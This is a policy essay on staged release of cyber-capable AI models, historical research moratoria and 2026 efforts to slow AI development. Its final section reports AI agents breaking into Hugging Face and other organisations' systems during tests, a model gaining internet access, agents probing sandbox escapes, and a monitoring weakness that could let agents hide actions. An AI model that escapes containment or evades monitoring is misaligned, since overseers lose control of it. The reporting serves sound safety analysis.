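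Google's restricted stage was much shorter. At the end of September it began giving trusted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks on each organisation, limits use to internal security teams, and prohibits sharing or resale. Google said it was still using feedback from early testers to adjust the guardrails for other users. It made Argon generally available to developers on 13 October, about two weeks after announcing it (Google, 2026).

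These stages are less like drug trials than they seem, because vetted defenders are the people least likely to misuse a model. They can show whether it is useful and whether it refuses legitimate work, but not what criminals would try. Companies partly make up for this by hiring testers to attack their safeguards. Anthropic also planned to launch new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, so it could improve them where a failure would matter less.

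The companies also decide for themselves when to begin the next stage, and they earn more once it begins. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

### The adaptation buffer

Restricting a model can give defenders time even if its developer learns nothing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide spread. She argues that society should use it to strengthen its defences, because nobody can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long.

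Her argument depends on two opposing cost trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few companies that can afford it. But matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Preventing everyone from getting a fixed ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance and become less effective over time.

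Toner prefers training power grid operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. It adds that limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses.

The available estimates suggest that the buffer is short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

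This lag limits what one developer can achieve. Suppose people foresee a capability *F* months before anyone has it. Its developer then withholds it for *S* months, and the first rival to release it without limits does so *L* months after the developer first had it. Society has

*F* + min(*S*, *L*)

months to prepare. If *F* is 3, *S* is 12 and *L* is 5, that is eight months. Withholding the capability for two years instead of one would still give eight months. After the fifth month the developer's restraint would deprive its own customers and hardly anyone else. Foreseeing the capability two months earlier, however, would add two full months. Toner accordingly supports modest delays to open releases together with better forecasting, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people make a bioweapon.

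Mythos Preview was announced in April, so a lag of four to seven months would put similar models between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. But one unrestricted release can end the buffer before many companies catch up. Neither estimate is firm, because a lag measured on earlier models may not hold for one that jumped ahead.

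The security expert Bruce Schneier (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had much of the capability Anthropic was withholding, and the restriction bought little time. Anthropic cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. That is decent evidence that it led other models in carrying out attacks, though not necessarily in finding flaws.

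Rivals can lengthen the buffer by restricting their own models, as OpenAI and Google did, but the least patient capable developer sets its length.

### How much time defenders need

A single software flaw doesn't take long to deal with. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the people who maintain open-source software took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The whole process takes about two months, and even a four-month buffer would be twice as long.

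The difficulty is the number of flaws. Anthropic expected its scans of open-source software to yield nearly 3,900 serious ones. By 22 May it had reported 530 of them to maintainers, who had patched 75. If maintainers patched another 75 every six weeks, fixing all 3,900 would take about six years. The actual time should be shorter, because many reports were recent and some patches go unannounced. But several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

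Later figures were no better. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted the entries in Anthropic's public record five months into the project. Only 9.8 per cent of findings across all severities had reached a maintainer, and 0.8 per cent had been fixed. The AI had made the search much faster, but people still had to confirm that many of the remaining findings were real and agree on repairs.

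Organisations that employ their own programmers did much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using a weaker Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A buffer of four to seven months may therefore be enough for a browser company but far too short for a volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of products.

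Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short. Several dangers might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

Most institutions move more slowly than software companies, and a major law usually takes far longer to pass than any of these buffers lasts. This matters more for other transformative options if rivals can copy them easily. A company copying an anti-ageing treatment might need years to build factories and run its own trials, but rivals might copy digital minds as quickly as they now match AI models. Legislators who wanted several years to decide on digital minds would need a rule that bound every developer.

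### Who gets the head start

Early users of a cyber model can repair their systems while everyone else waits, so their access is closer to a privilege than to the risk that the first patients in a drug trial take and later patients avoid. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion.

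Anthropic's choice is defensible. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a small bank that runs Linux is safer too. But the bank still has to find the flaws in its own programs, and attackers may turn to smaller organisations once the large ones are better protected.

Money can help with part of this. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source groups. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme over six months for organisations and people such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Subsidised model access does little for a maintainer who already has more reports than she can read, so paying people to write patches might protect more users per dollar.

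Nationality also affects who gets access. When the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it back first. A hospital elsewhere may run the same software and face the same attackers. OpenAI refuses to name its testers, which makes this kind of favouritism hard to detect, but publishing the list would help attackers choose companies to steal access from. An independent auditor could check the list without publishing it.

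A place in the first stage of life extension would carry the risk of a trial and the chance of extra years. Selling places would give that chance to the rich, and if places went only to the dying, researchers would learn little about healthy people. A lottery among everyone medically eligible would be fairer, and the people who lost it would provide a comparison group.

### Learning or merely waiting

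A developer that uses a stage to learn should be able to say beforehand which results would stop it from widening access. If no result would, the stage only delays wider access. "The right calibration" is too vague to identify such results. OpenAI could have named a maximum share of harmful requests that get past Astra's safeguards and a maximum share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block.

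It should also be possible to point to a decision that changed. Anthropic has some evidence of such a change. It published its first results after 45 days, half the time it had allowed itself, and reported that the main obstacle was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. In June it said it would shift its support towards disclosure and repair. VulnCheck's figures suggest that this had not yet cleared the backlog.

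Outsiders need a way to check such claims, and Schneier complains that Anthropic asks them to trust it. The company replies that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. It has partly addressed the complaint by publishing cryptographic hashes of some findings, short codes that will later let anyone confirm that its account of them has not changed. The hashes can show what Anthropic knew in April, but not whether anyone made good use of the following months.

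The best test of whether a staged introduction buys enough time would be to count how many essential systems had the patches installed by the time an unrestricted model of similar ability appeared. If a programme had more suitable applicants than places and admitted them by lottery, researchers could compare break-ins at the organisations it admitted with those at the organisations it turned away. For a stage as short as Google's, it would be enough for the company to list each guardrail it changed before 13 October and the tester's report that led to the change.

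## Whether moratoria hold

Staged introduction assumes that a small first step is safe enough. When it isn't, as with a probe that claims a whole star system, the usual alternative is a moratorium. A moratorium has to stop everybody and last until people have learned what they were waiting to learn or found a way to make the step safe.

### The parts of a moratorium

A moratorium has to specify what it bans, how long it lasts, when it can be lifted, how breaches will be detected, and how they will be punished. A moratorium on digital minds, for example, might ban running more than a thousand copies of any system that shows agreed signs of consciousness. It might last ten years, or less if researchers could show that such systems don't suffer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a company that broke the ban would lose its chips.

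A moratorium holds if nobody takes the forbidden step while it is in force, but that doesn't show it was a good idea. If its scope is vague, researchers can't tell what they may do. A moratorium with only an end date may expire before anyone has learned anything, and one with only a condition for lifting it may never end, which is Hanson's fear about the long reflection.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might have spread. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in July, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal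 viruses to DNA that copies itself.

The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique. They set no end date, but they wanted scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. They proposed no inspections or penalties.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, a biologist who had secretly done a forbidden experiment would have struggled to publish the results, which removed most of the reason for doing it.

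The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the participants agreed that most of the work should proceed under containment matched to its risk. The lowest of four containment levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks and showers. The participants also expected experiments to become many orders of magnitude safer with weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

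In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, but companies were free to ignore them. The following year, during a race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved DNA. The moratorium had ended before anyone was that close to a valuable product.

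### Gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, sometimes to find out whether a virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. After accidents at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would stop new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which it planned to do in less than a year. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

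The pause was weaker than its title suggests. That November, the U.S. Government (2014) told researchers that work under existing contracts had stopped, but that scientists with existing grants were only being asked to pause. Privately funded research was not covered. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes the NIH's director, Francis Collins, as saying that the pause affected 21 projects and that 10 eventually got exemptions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 18 projects and 7 exemptions.

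Even so, the pause stopped some experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading bird flu researcher, had been studying mutations without using live virus and would now propose testing them in viruses. The pause also affected work abroad, where a Dutch virologist had put American-approved projects on hold. It held as a limit on federal spending, but a ban that exempts a third or a half of the projects is a poor model for preventing a step that must never happen.

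The pause in funding for gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. Government advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished their recommendations in June 2016. The health department issued its review procedure 18 months later, on 19 December 2017, and the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert, would have preferred to see the procedure working before funding resumed.

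A second pause has also lasted longer than planned. An executive order of May 2025 led the NIH to suspend funding again that June, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government took more than fourteen months. Even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the NIH's list of 40 suspended experiments, according to Reason (2025), because some involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half the projects concerned tuberculosis. Both pauses suggest that when officials must write a new policy before a ban can be lifted, the delay may depend more on how quickly they work than on the evidence.

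### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. There was no formal global moratorium, but Chinese guidelines had prohibited the practice since 2003, and the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and at least one knew of a pregnancy, but they had no obvious authority to tell, and the public found out after the twins were born. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

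In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on editing heritable human DNA to produce a child. Laboratory research and treatments for existing patients would be exempt. Countries would voluntarily approve no such edits for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it had given public notice, evaluated the use openly and found broad support at home. Each country would be responsible for its own enforcement.

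Governments never jointly adopted this proposal, though many already had their own bans. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and he did not go ahead.

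Three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. Later that year the American start-up Preventive disclosed that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, but said it would not try to create a child until research showed that this was safe. Nobody has publicly confirmed the birth of another edited child since He's three. That record is encouraging but weak evidence, because an edited child looks like any other and the parents would have good reason to keep quiet.

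### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of them, Adamala and Glass, write that they had begun working towards a mirror cell around 2018. The ban they want has no end date and does not cover individual mirror molecules, which can make long-lasting drugs.

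Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reported in May 2026 that the moratorium had held. It gained its first real penalty in July. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would need a new law. Huxiu reports that by September no government had passed a law banning mirror-life research.

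Others want to go further. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* describes a July proposal from the research organisation RAND to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and a September conference on the subject in Singapore. But the ban has hardly been tested. In 2024 the scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investment, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Going two years without making one has therefore taken little restraint, but several of the people best able to speed up the work have stopped trying.

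### Why some bans held

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Heritable editing, since 2018 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Few | About 20 projects | Many laboratories and clinics | Few |
| Cost of entry | Moderate | High | Fairly low | Very high |
| Commercial demand | Little yet | Little | Some, and growing | None for whole organisms |
| Would others see a breach? | Yes, on publication | Yes, in grant records | Perhaps never | Probably, while the work needs large teams |
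| Benefit to the field | Avoided accidents and outside control | Disputed | Protects the reputation of ordinary gene therapy | Avoids a danger to everyone |
| Result | No known breach | Held for federal money, with exemptions | Earlier rules broken; no confirmed birth since | Held, but barely tested |

Mint gives five reasons why researchers held back from creating mirror life. The field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into creating the organism, the research community was small, no state had staked its position on creating it first, and the pioneers could be persuaded to give up their own work. Mint suggests that work might have continued if any one of these had been missing.

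A moratorium can apparently hold without agreement among researchers if someone controls something they need. During the gain-of-function pause, virologists disagreed sharply about the danger, and some never accepted the need for a pause, but most of the affected projects depended on one funder. Scientists working on recombinant DNA needed recognition from their colleagues. He Jiankui, who edited human embryos, needed little more than the embryos, a clinic and a widely available editing technique, so neither funders nor colleagues could easily stop him.

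These cases can't show which condition matters most, because small numbers, high costs and weak demand tended to occur together. The insulin episode is a slightly better guide. Many of the same biologists were working under the same kind of rules, but now they could compete to be first with a valuable product, and somebody broke the guidelines within a year. But this was only one breach, and the researchers did repeat the experiment properly.

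### The technologies nobody pursued

AI Impacts, the research group Grace helped found, has collected case studies of technologies that people did not pursue despite seemingly good reasons to. In her essay on slowing AI, Grace gives examples of her own, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that she says kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

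*Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds nuclear power, housing and even hairdressing to the list of things governments restrict. They think many of these rules do more harm than good. The strep vaccine ban supports their view, since it lasted for decades while people died of a disease the vaccine might have helped to prevent.

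These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever would pay. We can't use them to estimate how often bans work, because the people who compiled them were looking for cases of restraint. For that, researchers would need to list every serious attempt at a ban before checking how each turned out. The list would include the Hague declaration of 1899, in which governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers, including France and Germany, did not sign the renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed from the air in the First World War.

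Some apparent successes would turn out to be failures. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest programme in history to make them. A researcher compiling a list of moratoria in 1985 could easily have counted the Soviet Union as complying. Such a list can also miss real successes, because people forget technologies that a ban stopped before anyone saw them work.

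### If AI makes breaches cheaper

The Straits Times reports that AI and advances in synthetic biology are bringing mirror life closer. If AI could design a mirror cell and plan the experiments, the project might need only a few specialists instead of many. Berg and his co-signers could reach most of the people able to do the experiments they feared, but if anyone with a capable AI model and a rented laboratory could do such experiments, supporters of a moratorium wouldn't know whom to persuade.

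Suppose ten laboratories could take a forbidden step, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten hold back for ten years is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. With a hundred such laboratories, it falls below 1 per cent. To get back to 61 per cent, each laboratory's yearly chance would have to fall tenfold, to 0.05 per cent. These figures are invented and treat the laboratories as independent, but they show how much enforcement would have to improve to keep a ban equally likely to hold as more people become able to break it.

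The more bans there are at once, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If twenty options each needed a ten-year ban, and each ban had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all twenty held would be about 12 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each ban to have about a 99.5 per cent chance of holding. Officials would also have to write twenty sets of rules. At the speed of the 2014 gain-of-function process, writing them one after another would take 63 years, and writing them at the same time would require twenty groups of experts. Officials in a hurry might copy the vague wording that caught tuberculosis research in 2025.

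The new US policy already leaves a gap, because it generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents. An official group will monitor how AI and biology combine. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a ban on funding. Allowing design protects a great deal of useful research, but it also means that someone could legally produce a complete plan for a forbidden organism, and the ban could then prevent only its construction.

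### If AI helps to enforce the bans

AI could also make inspection cheaper. Under the US policy, scientists must state in writing whether their proposed work might be dangerous, and a review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. A false "no" therefore has at least a 75 per cent chance of not being audited. An AI could read every proposal and refer the doubtful ones to human reviewers. This would not cover laboratories that take no federal money and file no proposals.

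For such laboratories, inspectors might do better to look at orders placed with the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Suppose these companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them for banned projects. An AI that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one harmless order in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms, few enough for people to check. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, there would be about 10,000. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser could avoid ordering from these companies, so inspectors would also have to track those machines.

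The developers of the best AI models could also help enforce a moratorium. If a banned project needed help that only a few models could give, those companies could refuse to provide it, and the moratorium would again depend on the cooperation of only a few people. This would last only until open models caught up, which has recently taken several months.

Better monitoring could also make bans narrower. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments can allow more uses of AI chips when inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. Similarly, a regulator who could tell a mirror molecule for a drug from part of a mirror cell would not need to ban both. More people would be willing to obey a narrower ban. But AI that could read every order and laboratory record would give whoever ran it a dangerous amount of power, even if the ban were narrow.

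There is a little evidence about whether attackers or defenders would win. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported using AI to redesign known toxins so that many slipped past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The defenders did well, but they had help from the researchers who had redesigned the toxins. A 3 per cent miss rate is also far more serious for something that can reproduce than for a toxin, which cannot.

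Regular tests of this kind would show whether monitoring was keeping up. Each year, testers could place disguised orders, using the best AI models then available, and publish the share that suppliers shipped. Researchers could also estimate how many laboratories were able to take each banned step, and at what cost. If the number of laboratories grew tenfold while the share of orders shipped stayed the same, the pessimists would probably be right. If the share fell by the same factor, bans might remain about as reliable as they are now.

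The time between a breach and its discovery also matters. In He Jiankui's case, the authorities acted only after the twins had been born. A ban on an irreversible step requires monitoring that catches violations before that step, so one sign of adequate monitoring would be that authorities began to catch similar projects before the embryos were implanted. For mirror life, the equivalent test would be to plant a mock project, complete with purchases and staff, and see whether inspectors found it before the point where a real one could have produced a living cell.

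## The attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In 2026 several of the world's most valuable companies called for a slower pace of AI development, two of them stopped part of their work for a few weeks, and the United States and China began talks on AI's risks. These events are the closest thing yet to a test of whether rivals in AI can slow down together, although each company mostly acted alone. A slowdown in AI would require more than the 1974 pause in splicing DNA, when biologists gave up a few experiments that earned nobody any money. The companies would have to hold back their main product, and two rival governments would have to let them.

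### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, dropped that promise when it took effect on 24 February. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

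A company without a lead would fall behind if it paused, so the change makes sense for Anthropic. But at most one developer can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer followed the same rule, no more than one would ever pause, and none would if the leaders were tied, however dangerous their models were. The change also showed rivals that they can't rely on a promise a company makes to itself, because the company can withdraw it.

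### What the employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signers wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and the rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

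The developers asked for tools to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their personal comments, which show how much they disagreed about the next step. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

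John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, a developer holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same, so seeing their chief scientists on the list might make it more willing to hold back. But signing required very little, and Sawyer's comment shows that a person can want the tools to exist while doubting that anyone should use them. The signatures are better evidence that people inside the companies want the option of slowing down than that their employers would use it.

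Most of the published comments are about losing control of AI or its misuse. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, came closer to the case for pacing new options. He wrote that people need time to understand how large groups of people use advanced AI together, and that slower progress towards automated research would give them that time.

### The summer's halts

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered outside organisations' systems during similar tests. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. By their own accounts, the two companies stopped the following work:

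| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

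Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August halt. In September it used the time to cut off internet access and have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found and then restarted training.

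OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

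The timing of the announcement would also have been a problem for a joint halt. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also gives 1 October as the restart date. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its public statements, would have kept its own training paused for another 22 days while OpenAI trained, twice the length of OpenAI's halt.

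In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and doesn't crash. After a crash, aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, whichever airline owns it. But in the summer of 2026, each AI company suspended its own models after its own incidents, and nobody had the authority to suspend the other companies' models.

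### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. Second, the leading companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the United States and other democracies. Third, those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

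Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be the hardest. He argued that slowing this process from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

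That comparison makes cheating look less serious than it would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI's abilities double every four months and two equally advanced countries agree to slow to one doubling a year. If one secretly keeps to the old pace, after two years its AI will be 64 times as capable as at the start and the other's only four times, which puts the cheat ahead by a factor of 16. A country that hid a few extra missiles would still face the other side's deterrent, but the advantage from secretly developing AI faster grows every month. If inspectors discovered the breach after three months, the cheat would be only about 40 per cent ahead. Amodei's claim about strategic advantage is therefore reasonable only if inspection is quick.

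Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. That step was a promise to let outsiders look, which doesn't slow development by itself. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said development should slow.

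### Zuckerberg and Trump disagree

ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. That example supports his view if the danger lies in a single product that its maker can fix. But one company's delay barely changes the combined speed of all the companies, so it doesn't address concerns about that pace.

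Meta's AI leaders took different public positions. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division, had signed the July statement. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang wanted researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but he did not promise any delay at Meta in his essay.

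President Trump's opposition mattered more, because Amodei's second and third steps both need the US government. In September Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. By November he was slightly more open to regulation. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A slowdown long enough to matter would probably do that, because it would postpone profits that investors are already counting on.

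### The accord and the evaluators

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and independent outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it covers how companies oversee their work, not how fast they do it. This may be why Meta could sign it alongside companies that wanted to slow down.

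Outside evaluators did begin work. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's, as announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

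Anthropic's other arrangements give outsiders less independence. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs permission to publish its narrower reviews. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it pays for Accenture's evaluations and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

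OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks highly of the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitment under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. He hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to that pledge.

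An evaluator with access to a company's offices and computers cannot stop a training run, but it might help rivals trust one another. METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it now works with two of the main competitors. If both companies agreed to a halt and let METR confirm it, each could find out within days whether the other had restarted, instead of waiting weeks for an announcement. METR's current task is to assess risks, so the companies would also have to ask it to verify the halt.

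### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

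The channel addresses a danger that the summer's break-ins made easier to imagine. If American AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that this was not an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Even a well-designed channel would not slow AI development in either country, though it would reduce the risk of a war by mistake.

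In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. The exchange is a step towards the middle level of agreement on Amodei's scale, because countries that know each other's tests could more easily agree to require them, though the US and China had not done so.

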